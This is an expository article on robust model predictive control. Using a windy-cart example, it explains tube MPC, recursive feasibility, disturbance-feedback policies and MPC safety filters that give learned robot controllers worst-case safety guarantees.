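# Robust model predictive control as a source of worst-case guarantees for learned controllers

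## What does it mean to guarantee that a controller is safe?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of controlling a machine or industrial process by planning a short way ahead, applying the first action of the plan, and then planning again from the system's new state. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used MPC since the 1980s, and researchers now run it on drones and walking robots. Robust MPC is a stricter form that requires a mathematical proof that the system will stay within its safety limits under every disturbance inside a stated bound.

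Controllers trained on data, usually neural networks, come with no proof of this kind, and engineers would like to provide one. The hardest case is when the disturbance is another agent, such as a human driver, whose habits the controller is learning while it drives.

### Planning, acting and planning again

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a cart, these are its position and speed. The input is the quantity the controller chooses, such as the cart's acceleration. Constraints are limits on the state or the input, like the end of the track or the strength of the motor. The horizon is the number of steps the plan covers.

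Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes MPC as a loop. The controller estimates the current state, then solves an optimisation problem to find the lowest-cost input sequence that keeps every predicted state and input within the constraints. It applies the first input of that sequence, measures the state again, shifts the horizon forward by one step and solves a new problem. The remaining inputs are only a forecast, and the next solution usually replaces them.

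A very small system is enough to show where this can go wrong. Take a cart on a short track, with position $x$, and let

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |x_k| \le 1, \quad |u_k| \le 0.5, \quad |w_k| \le 0.1.$$

At each step $k$, the controller moves the cart by $u$, up to 0.5 either way, and the wind also moves it by $w$, up to 0.1 either way. The cart must stay between −1 and 1. The wind is the disturbance, meaning any influence on the state that the controller did not choose. A guarantee has to hold for every disturbance in a bounded set, called the disturbance set, which here is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1.

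Ordinary MPC can fail when it has to hold the cart at 1, because it predicts as if there were no wind. Once the cart is at 1, the best plan is to apply zero input, because every predicted position is then 1, the cost is zero, and no prediction breaks a limit. The controller applies that input, but a gust pushes the cart by 0.1, and the next measurement is 1.1. The new plan has to start from 1.1 and keep every position, including the first, at or below 1. No input can change where the cart already is, so the planning problem has no solution and the controller has nothing to apply.

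A programmer could get the solver running again by dropping the limit on the current position and constraining only the later ones. The solver would then return an input of −0.1 or less, and the cart would come back within the limit. But this repair would be too late if the limit was a wall, because the cart would already have hit it.

A safe input was always available to the cart in the windy example. If the controller had applied −0.1 at position 1, the next position would have been between 0.8 and 1.0 whatever the wind did. By contrast, Lee works out a case in which a cart approaches a wall at 1 metre per second with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. If only 0.15 metres remain, every input fails, and replanning more often does not help. In the windy example, the planner missed the safe input because its planning problem did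 not require an input that was safe in every wind. Robust MPC adds that requirement by planning against stricter limits than the real ones.

### Recursive feasibility

A planning problem is feasible if at least one input sequence satisfies all its constraints. An MPC scheme is recursively feasible if feasibility at the current step guarantees feasibility at every later step. *Model Predictive Control using MATLAB* (2023) calls this property persistent feasibility. Without it, the constraints in the planning problem guarantee little, because they bind the controller only while the problem has a solution.

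The property can be lost even without wind or any other disturbance. Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, works through a case in which the plan runs up to the edge of the limits and the next problem has no solution. This happens easily with a short horizon, because the plan can meet the limits at every step it covers but leave no way to meet them one step later. The usual remedy is to require the plan to finish in a set of states where the controller could stay forever. There is then always a valid plan at the next step, which is the old one with its first input removed and one more step inside that set added at the end.

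The windy cart meets this requirement, because in still air a cart at 1 can stay at 1 forever, but it still fails. The argument about reusing the old plan assumes that the system arrives exactly where the plan predicted. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out in its own proof that this assumption does not hold under a disturbance. Here, the plan predicted 1, but the cart was measured at 1.1. A guarantee for a system with disturbances therefore needs an argument that covers every place the disturbance could have put the system.

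### Controllers that learn

A learned controller chooses its actions using a model trained on data. The model is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical score, mostly in simulation. After training, the network maps each observation straight to an action. Lee's practical reason for wanting this is that MPC must finish an optimisation before every control deadline, and that optimisation is hard for a robot whose feet or fingers keep making and breaking contact. A network moves the computation into training, where there is plenty of time.

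MPC checks its predictions against the constraints at every step. A plain neural network makes no such check when it runs, and the constraints have usually entered its training only as a penalty in the score. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2021 review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, places this approach at the lowest of three safety levels, where constraint satisfaction is "encouraged". At the second level, constraints are satisfied with a stated probability, and at the third, their satisfaction is guaranteed. A developer whose training only encouraged safety has to find evidence of it elsewhere, starting with testing.

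### Safe in tests

A clean test record shows only that the controller handled the disturbances that occurred in the tests. Many others are possible, and failures often depend on a particular sequence of them. Suppose a learned controller for the cart fails only when ten gusts in a row push to the right by more than 0.05. If the wind is uniformly random, a ten-step test will contain that sequence about once in a million runs, so a thousand clean runs would almost certainly have missed it.

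Real controllers have weaknesses of this sort. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to make a four-legged robot fall, using only disturbances within ranges that field experience suggested were realistic. One target was a walking controller that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in difficult underground terrain, and was about as well tested as any such controller at the time. The second network found sequences of small errors in the robot's sensed orientation, commands and footing that could make it fall. On flat ground, errors in the observations alone could do so.

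Fixing the weakness did not guarantee safety either. In a simpler simulated experiment, Shi and colleagues let the attacker push a walking robot with up to 100 newtons along each axis, but sideways in one direction only, and the robot fell. They retrained the controller on those pushes, then trained a new attacker that could push from both sides. The robot fell again, mostly to pushes from the side that the retraining had not covered. Retraining had improved the controller, but nobody could say how bad its worst case might still be.

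### Safe with a stated probability

Testing can support a stronger claim if the tester treats the runs as a random sample. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for a buyer who receives a learned controller as a sealed program. The buyer runs $N$ independent episodes and counts the failures, where an episode fails if it misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. Counting both stops a controller from looking safe by ending every episode early. The buyer then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, the failure probability $p$ at which that many failures or fewer would occur with only a small probability $\delta$.

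If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $N$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives an upper bound of $p = 1 - \delta^{1/N}$, or roughly $3/N$ when $\delta$ is 5%. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give figures for robot trials of ordinary size. The true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million episodes without a failure.

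This number is valid only for the distribution that produced the episodes. GS and colleagues require independent and identically distributed episodes, which they get by resetting the simulator and drawing fresh noise each time. They issue a separate certificate for each level of noise. A certificate no longer applies if the noise in use differs from the noise in the tests. Gao and colleagues make the same reservation about robustness to changed conditions.

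The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on whether the probability applies to each time step or to the whole run. Many designs limit the chance of a violation at each step. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) points out that this does not make the whole run safe with the same probability. For example, a controller that is safe at each step with probability 99%, independently of the other steps, completes 100 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time.

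### Safe for every disturbance in a bounded set

A worst-case guarantee states that for every sequence of disturbances $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ in the disturbance set, every state and every input stays within its limits. It assumes no probability distribution over the disturbances. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves a typical recent theorem of this form. If the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, and the system satisfies its constraints at all times for all disturbances in the set. The guarantee therefore covers the sequence of ten rightward gusts, whether the gusts come from chance or from somebody who wants the cart to crash.

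The guarantee holds only if the assumed set of disturbances includes those that actually occur. For the cart, the theorem would not cover a gust of 0.11. Brunke and colleagues stress that a proof of safety can rest only on what the engineer assumed when describing the problem. Lee lists some of what that description may leave out, including errors in the model and in the state estimate, delays, and behavior between samples. Some disturbances, such as Gaussian noise (the standard bell curve), have no bound in principle. *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) notes that with unbounded disturbances it is in general impossible to guarantee both feasibility and constraint satisfaction at every step. To get a worst-case guarantee for Gaussian noise, an engineer must first truncate the distribution, which means assuming that values beyond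 some limit never occur.

A worst-case guarantee ignores how likely each disturbance is. The controller must guard against a disturbance that comes once a century just as it guards against one that comes every second. Conservatism is the performance lost, or the plans ruled out, by guarding against events that seldom or never happen. *A Contingency Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Learning* (Geurts, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) describes robust MPC as rigorous but often overly conservative for this reason. It describes MPC that learns from data as performing better, but calls rigorous guarantees for it an open research problem.

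### When the disturbance is another agent

Brunke and colleagues list "other agents whose dynamics and plans are not known" as a source of uncertainty. The ego is the agent under control. An opponent is another agent whose actions affect the ego's safety, whether or not it is hostile, so a driver in the next lane counts as one. An opponent model is a prediction of the opponent's actions, or of a set that contains them.

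If the wind in the example is replaced by an opponent that can shove the cart by up to 0.1 per step, the ego must aim no higher than 0.9 to be safe against every possible shove. If the opponent never shoves harder than 0.02 over a thousand steps, a controller that learns from this record will shrink the disturbance set to match and aim at 0.98, much closer to where the work is. When the opponent then shoves with its full 0.1, the cart ends up at 1.08, past the limit of 1.

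Sometimes the larger bound makes a guarantee impossible. If the opponent could shove by 0.51, slightly more than the largest input, a steady push would carry the cart outward by at least 0.01 per step whatever the ego did, and no controller could guarantee safety. Similarly, if a car has to allow for everything nearby drivers are physically able to do, there may be no gap that is provably safe to enter. A learned model of how people actually drive would let the car enter most of those gaps.

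*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) described the same tradeoff for a machine with partly unknown dynamics. The bound should be as tight as possible, so that the controller is free to act and learn, yet wide enough to contain the true dynamics. An opponent is harder to bound because it can choose when to change its behavior. It can behave mildly for a thousand steps and then stop, possibly in response to something the ego did. A worst-case proof therefore needs a large, fixed bound on the opponent, but a learned opponent model is useful because it narrows that bound. Can a controller act on the narrow bound while it holds and still be provably safe at the step where it fails?

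## How does robust model predictive control turn a bound into a proof?

The most direct way to bring the wind into the planning problem is min-max MPC. The controller looks for the inputs whose cost is lowest when the disturbance does its worst, and requires the constraints to hold for every disturbance in the set. For the cart, with a horizon of $N$ steps and a cost $J$, the problem is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \max_{|w_i|\le 0.1}\ J \qquad \text{subject to } |x_i|\le 1,\ |u_i|\le 0.5 \text{ for every wind sequence.}$$

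*A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach as conceptually appealing but too computationally demanding to be practical. The form written here also has a more basic fault, since it has no solution when the horizon is long enough.

### Why a fixed list of inputs fails

If the plan is a fixed list of inputs, the cart's position after $k$ steps is

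$$x_k = x_0 + (u_0 + \dots + u_{k-1}) + (w_0 + \dots + w_{k-1}).$$

The wind can make the last bracket anything from $-0.1k$ to $0.1k$, so the rest of the sum has to stay within $1 - 0.1k$ of the centre. That margin is 0.5 after five steps and zero after ten, when the planned position must be exactly 0. By the eleventh step, the two extreme winds carry the cart to points 2.2 apart on a track of length 2, so no list of inputs works, even for a cart that starts in the middle.

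But the cart is easy to control. If it starts at the centre, a controller that measures the position at every step and steers straight back keeps it within 0.1 of the centre forever. The prediction made with the fixed list misses this because it covers eleven steps of wind as if nobody would measure the position again. Real MPC does measure and replan, so the prediction is far too pessimistic.

Scokaert and Mayne, in a 1998 paper on min-max feedback MPC, addressed this problem by planning a rule for choosing inputs instead of the inputs themselves, so that the input at each step can depend on what the wind has done so far. For a linear system like the cart, the plan only has to consider the extreme gusts, 0.1 to the left and 0.1 to the right, because a plan that copes with these can be adapted to anything in between. But the number of possible histories doubles at every step. The plan needs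 one input now, two for the next step, four for the step after, and 1,023 in all for a horizon of ten. A horizon of twenty needs more than a million. Goulart and Kerrigan (2005), in *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints*, cite this growth as the reason many researchers settled for compromises that perform less well but that a computer can solve in time.

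### Splitting the state into a plan and an error

Tube MPC is the best known of these compromises. It still plans a rule, but the engineer fixes most of it in advance. The next few steps follow the version from *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005).

The controller plans a path for an imaginary cart in still air, with position $z$ and input $v$. A feedback rule then pulls the real cart towards the imaginary one:

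$$z_{k+1} = z_k + v_k, \qquad u_k = v_k + K(x_k - z_k).$$

The number $K$ is the feedback gain. Write $e_k = x_k - z_k$ for the error, the distance between the real cart and the plan. Subtracting the plan's equation from the real cart's gives

$$e_{k+1} = (1+K)\,e_k + w_k.$$

The plan cancels out of the error equation, so the error behaves the same way whatever the plan is, and an engineer can bound it once, before the controller has planned anything. For a linear system with several states, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, the same subtraction gives $e_{k+1} = (A+BK)e_k + w_k$.

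With $K = -0.5$, the feedback removes half of the error at each step. If the error is at most 0.2 in magnitude, half of it is at most 0.1, and the wind adds at most 0.1, so the next error is also at most 0.2. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is therefore a robust invariant set, which the error never leaves for any disturbance within its bound. No smaller interval is invariant, because a steady wind of 0.1 drives the error from 0 to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and on toward 0.2. For any gain between −2 and 0, the error bound is $0.1/(1-|1+K|)$.

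The tube is the sequence of intervals from $z_k - 0.2$ to $z_k + 0.2$, and the real cart is always inside it. Constraint tightening reduces the plan's limits to leave room for this error. The real cart may be up to 0.2 further from the centre than planned, so the plan must stay within 0.8 of the centre. The feedback may need up to $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ of the motor's strength, so the planned input must stay within 0.4.

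The size of the tube depends on the gain as well as on the wind:

| Gain $K$ | Largest error | Limit on planned position | Limit on planned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A gain of −1 is best for this cart because it cancels each gust in a single step, so the error is never larger than the latest gust. If the cart has to work at the edge of the track, the plan can sit at 0.9 instead of 0.8 without needing more input. The remaining 0.1 is unavoidable because the wind moves the cart after the controller has chosen its input. With a gain of −0.5, half of the 0.2 margin is avoidable conservatism caused by the poor choice of gain.

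A machine with momentum has no such perfect gain, because an input that corrects the position also disturbs the speed. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, choose the feedback by optimisation to use up as little as possible of the state and input limits. Their test system has a position, a speed and disturbances of up to 0.5 in each. In the tube calculated from the feedback they report, the error takes up half of the distance between the target and each state limit, and about 37% of the available input.

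Mayne and colleagues' tube has the same width at every step of the plan. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) compares this with another widely used version, in which the tube starts with zero width at the measured state and widens along the plan. For the cart with a gain of −0.5, the limits on the planned position would be 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on towards 0.8. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies this version to a two-wheeled balancing robot. Each step keeps 81.5% of the previous tube size and adds a fixed amount for the new disturbance, so by the end of the 20-step horizon the tube is about 5.3 times as wide as after one step.

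### The problem the controller solves

Like MPC without disturbances, tube MPC needs each plan to end in a safe region, called the terminal set. From any planned state in this set, a simple rule called the terminal controller can keep the plan within the tightened limits forever.

For the cart, the rule $v = -0.5z$ works. Within 0.8 of the centre, it gives an input of at most 0.4 and halves the distance to the centre, so the next planned position is also within 0.8. The terminal set can therefore be the whole tightened track. The set is smaller for a cart with momentum. For Lee's cart approaching a wall, it could not include any state from which the brakes can no longer stop the cart in time.

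With the target at the centre of the track, the complete planning problem is

$$\min_{z,\,v}\ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left(z_i^2 + v_i^2\right) + \tfrac{5}{3}z_N^2$$

$$\text{subject to } |x - z_0| \le 0.2,\quad z_{i+1} = z_i + v_i,\quad |z_i|\le 0.8,\quad |v_i|\le 0.4,\quad |z_N|\le 0.8.$$

The last term of the cost matters for stability. The controller can choose any starting point $z_0$ for the plan, as long as the measured position $x$ lies inside the tube around it. Mayne and colleagues introduced this freedom, and the proof depends on it.

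The wind affects the problem only through the numbers 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which the engineer worked out beforehand. The controller solves an ordinary quadratic program (a quadratic cost with linear constraints), and Raković and Mayne call the increase in complexity over MPC without disturbances marginal.

At position 1, where ordinary MPC failed, the constraints allow the plan to start only at $z_0 = 0.8$. The planned input $v_0$ cannot be positive there, because a positive input would take the plan past its limit. The feedback adds $-0.5 \times 0.2 = -0.1$, so the controller applies $-0.1$ or less, which is the safe input that ordinary MPC missed.

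### The shifted plan

Recursive feasibility now has a short proof. Suppose that the problem has a solution at the current step, with positions $z_0, \dots, z_N$ and inputs $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$. The controller applies $u = v_0 - 0.5(x - z_0)$, the wind blows, and the cart arrives at a new position $x^+$. To show that the next problem also has a solution, drop the first step of the old plan and append one step of the terminal controller:

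$$\text{positions } z_1, \dots, z_N,\ 0.5z_N, \qquad \text{inputs } v_1, \dots, v_{N-1},\ -0.5z_N.$$

This shifted plan has to satisfy every constraint of the new problem. The starting condition comes first, because only there does the wind matter. The error equation gives

$$|x^+ - z_1| = |0.5(x - z_0) + w| \le 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2,$$

so the new position lies inside the tube around the new starting point. The steps kept from the old plan follow the still-air equation and respect 0.8 and 0.4, because they did so in the old plan and the limits have not changed. The old plan ended in the terminal set, so the appended input is at most 0.4 and the new final position is at most 0.4, which is again in the terminal set. Every constraint holds, and the new problem has at least one solution.

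Meeting the tightened limits ensures that the cart meets the real ones, because at every step its position is at most $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$ and its input at most $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$. Since a solution at any step implies one at the next, a solution at the start implies one at every later step. This cart can start anywhere on the track, because every position is within 0.2 of some point in the tightened track.

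The controller doesn't have to follow the shifted plan, because the proof requires only that a feasible plan exists. The solver will normally find a plan with a lower objective value. If it misses its deadline, the controller can fall back on the shifted plan and apply $v_1 - 0.5(x^+ - z_1)$, which takes almost no computation and preserves the guarantee.

The proof uses the disturbance bound directly in the inequality for the starting condition. A gust of 0.11 at the wrong moment would make the error 0.21, which is outside the tube, and the proof would fail. The step "the limits have not changed" also depends on the bound, because the engineer derived 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 from the figure of 0.1. If someone raises the bound to 0.12 while the cart is running, the tube widens to 0.24, the limit on the plan drops to 0.76, and a shifted plan that reaches 0.8 violates it. This cart would still have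 another valid plan, but the proof no longer provides one, and a machine with momentum might have none. A controller that revises its disturbance bound from data therefore needs a further argument.

### Where the system settles

A cart could stay within its limits while wandering about the track forever, so an engineer also wants stability results, which show that the system approaches its target. The cart cannot be expected to come to rest at the centre, however, because the wind never stops.

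The proof uses the shifted plan again, this time to compare costs. The shifted plan drops the old plan's first step, which removes $z_0^2 + v_0^2$ from the cost. The appended step adds $1.25z_N^2$, but the terminal cost falls by the same amount, from $\tfrac{5}{3}z_N^2$ to a quarter of that. The factor of 5/3 was chosen to make these two changes cancel. The cost of the new best plan is therefore at least $z_0^2 + v_0^2$ lower than that of the old one, regardless of the wind.

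Because the cost keeps falling by that amount, $z_0$ converges to zero. The real cart stays within 0.2 of $z_0$, so it ends up within 0.2 of the centre. Raković and Mayne call the general result robust exponential stability of the invariant set, which replaces the single target point of a system without disturbances. It means that the distance from the state to the set shrinks at least as fast as $c\gamma^k$, for some constant $c$ and some $\gamma$ below 1.

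The theorem does not guarantee how well the controller performs under wind. The planner minimises the cost of the imaginary cart in still air, and the resulting plan may be far from the best one in a gale. Köhler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method and suggest adding a term for the tube's size to the cost, which would make the controller more cautious.

### Choosing the feedback online

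A fixed gain reacts to every gust in the same way. A better controller might react gently in open space and firmly near a limit, but it would have to choose the feedback together with the plan at every step. This is hard because each gain acts on a state that earlier gains have already changed, so the gains multiply one another.

Goulart and Kerrigan show the difficulty on the same equation as the cart's, $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$, with inputs up to 3 and disturbances up to 1. The system starts at 0 with zero input. The next two inputs are $u_1 = ax_1$ and $u_2 = bx_2$, and the planner has to choose the gains $a$ and $b$. Since $x_1 = w_0$ and $x_2 = (1+a)w_0 + w_1$, the input limits become

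$$|a| \le 3, \qquad |b(1+a)| + |b| \le 3.$$

The gains $(-1, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$ each satisfy both limits, but their average, $(0, 2)$, could need an input of 4, which breaks the second limit. A convex set contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members, so the set of acceptable gains is not convex. Efficient solvers rely on convexity, and without it they can stop at a poor answer or find none.

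The way round this is to make each input depend on past disturbances instead of past states:

$$u_i = v_i + \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} M_{i,j}\,w_j.$$

The controller can calculate each past disturbance by comparing the state it predicted with the state it measured. In the example, $u_1 = M_{1,0}w_0$ and $u_2 = M_{2,0}w_0 + M_{2,1}w_1$, so the limits are $|M_{1,0}| \le 3$ and $|M_{2,0}| + |M_{2,1}| \le 3$. The limits contain no products of coefficients, and the set of acceptable choices is convex. Goulart and Kerrigan prove that for every acceptable rule of the form "planned input plus gains times all states so far", some disturbance-feedback rule produces the same inputs and states, and that the reverse also holds. The equivalence can fail if the designer restricts the pattern of gains, for example by letting each input depend only on the latest state.

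*Optimization over state feedback policies for robust control with constraints* (Goulart, Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2006) builds a complete MPC scheme on this result. The scheme satisfies the constraints at all times for every allowed disturbance sequence. It is also input-to-state stable, which means that the final distance from the target depends on the actual size of the disturbances and shrinks to zero if they die away. For a ten-step horizon on the cart, the rule has 45 feedback coefficients and ten planned inputs, compared with 1,023 inputs for the tree of histories. It needs fewer because the scheme allows only rules that are linear in the gusts, so a nonlinear rule could in principle control the cart from states where this scheme finds no plan.

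Even so, the number of coefficients grows with the square of the horizon $N$. *Efficient Robust Optimization for Robust Control with Constraints* gives the time per solver iteration as order $N^6$ if the solver does not exploit the problem's structure. Doubling the horizon would then make each iteration take about 64 times as long.

System level synthesis is another name for much the same idea, with different quantities as the unknowns. The planner chooses how the whole system should respond to each gust. On the cart, let $\phi^x_{k,j}$ be the displacement at step $k$ caused by a unit gust at step $j$, and $\phi^u_{k,j}$ the input that answers it. These obey

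$$\phi^x_{j+1,j} = 1, \qquad \phi^x_{k+1,j} = \phi^x_{k,j} + \phi^u_{k,j},$$

and the limit on position becomes

$$|z_k| + 0.1\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}|\phi^x_{k,j}| \le 1.$$

The sum is the width of the tube, which is now part of the optimisation. A gain of −0.5 gives responses of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2 and reproduce the margin of 0.2. A gain of −1 gives a response of 1 followed by zeros. *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses this description to combine tubes and disturbance feedback in one framework.

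### Nonlinear machines

All of this relied on the plan cancelling out of the error equation, which happens only in linear systems. In a car at the limit of its tyres' grip, the same steering correction has a different effect at each speed, so the error depends on the plan. The engineer can no longer compute one tube in advance and use it around any planned path.

Köhler and colleagues deal with this by assuming that some feedback law exists that pulls any two nearby paths together, shrinking a suitable measure of the distance between them by a factor $\rho < 1$ at every step. Control theorists call such a system incrementally stabilisable. A single number $s$ can then describe the tube, and the controller predicts it along with the state:

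$$s_{k+1} = \rho s_k + \bar w_k, \qquad g_j(x_k, u_k) + c_j s_k \le 0.$$

Here $g_j \le 0$ is one of the original constraints, $c_j$ converts the size of the tube into a margin for that constraint, and $\bar w_k$ bounds the disturbance. For the cart, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\bar w = 0.1$ reproduce the widening tube of 0, 0.1, 0.15 and so on. The bound may depend on the planned state and input, so if uncertainty is greater at high speed, the planner can keep the tube narrower by slowing down.

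Their theorem has the same structure as the one for the cart. The shifted plan starts from the measured state, and the feedback law steers it back towards the old plan. The tube around the shifted plan is smaller than the old tube by at least the distance the path has moved, so it fits inside the old tube, where every constraint already held. The controller never has to calculate the feedback law while it runs, because the proof uses only the law's existence and a few constants that describe it. The engineer has to establish that the law exists and that the constants are right, which may be most of the work for a complicated machine.

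The method adds one state and one input to the planning problem. A tube whose shape could change freely along the path would be tighter, but Köhler and colleagues calculate that it would add 78 states and 48 inputs for a drone with 12 states and four inputs.

Recent papers use tube shapes between these extremes. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) uses ellipsoids and notes that the tube's geometry largely determines the trade-off between computing effort and conservatism. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses flat-sided sets whose shape the controller adjusts while it runs. For systems whose equations are differences of convex functions, it proves recursive feasibility while solving only one convex program per step. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026)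 uses a tube of fixed shape and varying size to account for bounded errors in the tyre model. With its constraints tightened this way, the controller keeps a racing car within them at the limits of grip.

The 2025 theorem quoted earlier, from *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, covers controllers that choose the feedback online for a nonlinear system. The controller approximates the machine by a linear model around the planned path and treats the approximation error as an extra disturbance. If the real state may be up to $\tau$ away from the plan, this error is at most a constant times $\tau^2$. Doubling the tube's width therefore quadruples the error it must allow for, and a larger error requires a wider tube. The solver therefore has to find a plan, a feedback rule and tube widths that are consistent with one another.

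The shifted-plan proof must be modified here because the linear models are specific to the old path. A new path starting at the measured state would need different models, and the old tube might not fit them. The controller therefore keeps the old path and adds a second, linear path for the real state's deviation from it. The models do not change, so the shifted plan still satisfies the constraints.

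### Computing time

The extra computing time that robustness requires used to be a serious objection, but it is now small for machines of moderate size. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* gives times for one solver iteration on a 2020 laptop. The last column gives the time spent updating the feedback, a step that MPC without a robustness guarantee would not need.

| System | States | Horizon (steps) | Total time (ms) | Feedback update (ms) |
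|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 15 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 40 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Landing rocket | 17 | 15 | 19.7 | 1.0 |
| Landing rocket | 17 | 40 | 133.8 | 2.2 |

The rocket's controller had 50 milliseconds to make each decision, which was ample for a horizon of 15 steps but not for one of 40. On a radiation-hardened space processor, the main optimisation alone took 2.8 seconds for ten steps.

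However, the proof does not cover the fast rocket controller, which ignores the approximation error from the linear models, leaves out the terminal constraints and drops the second path that the proof needs. This controller landed the simulated rocket within all its limits, while one that only penalised violations broke several of them. The full version ran on the pole and cart with a general-purpose solver, which was extremely slow.

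*Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) moved the computation to a graphics processor, which can process all the steps of a plan in parallel. On a simple car model with a 100-step horizon, the solver took 27 milliseconds, compared with 630 milliseconds for the best earlier method on an ordinary processor. With 1,000 steps, it took 0.8 seconds, compared with about three minutes. For four-legged and humanoid robots with 61 and 75 states, it computed robust controllers in about 20 milliseconds on average. A real four-legged robot using the solver walked around an obstacle and stayed inside its tube throughout.

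In simulation, Fang and Chou compared their controller with ordinary MPC on a small drone that had to fly past an obstacle in disturbed air. Ordinary MPC crashed in 6 of 31 runs and the robust controller in none. By the formula for tests without a failure, 31 clean runs could not rule out a failure rate of about 9%, so a stronger claim has to come from the proof. Fang and Chou do not formally include the error of their linear models, though they note that a bound on it could be added if the controller were made more conservative. To save time on the robot, the controller also performs only one round of linearisation and optimisation per control step. This is fast enough for a walking robot, but a worst-case guarantee would still need a bound on the linear models' error.

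## How can a learned controller inherit the guarantee?

The feasibility proof for robust MPC does not depend on the objective function. It requires only that the controller always applies the first input of a plan that meets the tightened limits, so learning can influence the choice of plan. Engineers can use the planner to correct a learned controller's actions, train a network to copy the planner, or let a learning algorithm adjust the planner's settings.

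### Filtering the learned controller's actions

A safety filter is a module that passes a controller's proposed action if it is provably safe and otherwise replaces it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, build one out of MPC. At each step the learned controller proposes an input $u_L$, and the filter solves

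$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u_L - v_0\|$$

$$\text{subject to } z_0 = x,\quad z_{i+1} = f(z_i, v_i),\quad z_i \in \bar X_i,\quad v_i \in \bar U_i,\quad z_N \in \bar S.$$

Here $x$ is the measured state, $f$ is the model, $\bar X_i$ and $\bar U_i$ are the tightened limits at step $i$, and $\bar S$ is the tightened terminal set. The filter applies $v_0$ and keeps the rest of the plan as a backup, which would bring the system safely to the terminal set even if the learned controller never made another acceptable proposal. If some feasible plan starts with $u_L$, the minimum is zero and the filter applies $u_L$ unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest input that starts a feasible plan.

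For the windy cart, the filter can keep every constraint of the tube problem and replace only the objective, which becomes $|u_L - u|$, where $u = v_0 - 0.5(x - z_0)$. Suppose the cart is at 0.8 and the network proposes $u_L = 0.3$, which would carry it to 1.1 in still air. The largest input with a backup is 0.1, so the filter applies 0.1, and the cart lands between 0.8 and 1.0 whatever the wind does. At position 0.3, the filter would apply the same proposal unchanged.

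The filter must look further ahead when the machine has momentum. Suppose Lee's cart is 0.3 metres from the wall, travelling towards it at 1 metre per second, and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. The network proposes to coast for a tenth of a second. The cart would not hit the wall in that time, but it would then have 0.2 metres left and need 0.25 to stop. The filter therefore finds no backup that begins with coasting. Instead, it brakes at about 0.95 metres per second squared, roughly half of full braking, which leaves just enough room to stop.

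Safety does not depend on how the controller learned, because $u_L$ appears only in the cost. The filter chooses from the same set of plans whether the proposal comes from a well-trained network, an untrained one or one an adversary trained to crash the cart. Every plan in that set meets the tightened limits, so by the shifted-plan argument there will be another such plan at the next step. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that the proposals could equally come from a student driver.

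The shifted plan needs one extra step inside the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the system may leave, as long as a known controller keeps it within the real limits from there. The full-length problem may then have no solution. If so, the filter shortens the horizon by one step. The remainder of the last backup, corrected for any model error, always solves this shorter problem. The filter keeps shortening the horizon until a full-length plan exists again or the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

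The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a simpler variant called model predictive shielding. The shield simulates a fixed fallback policy, such as full braking, from the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the simulation stays within the limits, the shield applies the proposed action. Otherwise, it applies the fallback policy. This avoids the optimisation, but it cannot make a small correction. In the example with the wall, the shield would brake at the full 2 metres per second squared.

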